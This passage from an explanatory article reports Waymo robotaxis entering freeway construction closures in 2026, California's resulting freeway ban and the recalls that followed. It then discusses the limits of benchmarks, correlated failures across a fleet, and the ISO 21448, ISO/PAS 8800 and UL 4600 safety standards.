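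*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered another active closure, on Route 101, on November 5. In a second incident, on Highway 280, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's motor vehicle department barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective November 11. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the department's reason, "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". Waymo replied that the incidents near the Route 101 site had involved no collisions or injuries, and it restricted its freeway service in other states while it reviewed its performance.

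*Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that Waymo issued two more recalls within days after the ban was announced. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488.

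Object-level benchmarks would probably not have predicted these failures. Traffic cones are among the most common objects in CODA. A detector that boxed every cone at a lane closure would get a perfect score, but the car also has to understand that a row of cones closes the lane behind it.

The dates also show that failures in a fleet are not independent. Five cars made the same mistake in Phoenix on one day, and seven did so in the Bay Area on another, because they ran the same software and met similar closures. A software fault can affect every car that meets the same new situation, whereas a human driver's misjudgement usually affects one car. A long record without such a fault is therefore weaker evidence of how the fleet will handle the next unusual closure than the mileage suggests.

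The crash record and the freeway ban are compatible because the injury statistics compare Waymo with human drivers on surface streets and count only crashes that caused an injury, while the ban concerns a danger on freeways that had not yet hurt anyone. The 271 million miles are much better evidence of overall safety on surface streets than a handful of incidents. But the repeated entries into freeway construction zones are better evidence of safety in those zones, especially because they continued after a fix meant to stop them.

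### What the safety standards require

Three industry documents cover the gap between test data and operation. A public benchmark score is not sufficient proof of safety under any of them.

ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, covers hazards that arise although nothing in the vehicle has broken, for example when a working camera system fails to recognise an overturned lorry. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

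| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Test, and reduce the risk | Confirm that the system behaves as intended |
| Unknown | Search for these, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable | No action needed |

Corner-case datasets mainly help with known hazards. Once a team has photographed and labelled a tyre in the lane, developers know about that scenario and can test it. For unknown hazards, developers need other evidence, such as long drives on varied roads or randomly generated simulations. ISO 21448 also calls for monitoring for new hazards after a vehicle goes on sale.

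ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to the AI components of road vehicles. It requires developers to specify, check and maintain datasets, much as they do software. They must consider whether the data are complete and representative enough for the intended use, and keep test data independent of training data. Randomly splitting one collection can provide some independence but doesn't make the collection representative, so a developer who relies on a held-out score must separately justify assuming that the data represent the intended use.

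UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, requires a safety case, in which the developer states claims about safety, gives evidence for each and explains why the evidence supports the claim. The standard sets no pass mark for perception and does not prescribe a particular test, but it asks developers to consider what they may have overlooked and to monitor, during operation, whether the assumptions behind the safety case still hold. If a developer claims that its cars recognise closed lanes, a car entering a construction zone would count as evidence against the safety case even if nobody was hurt.
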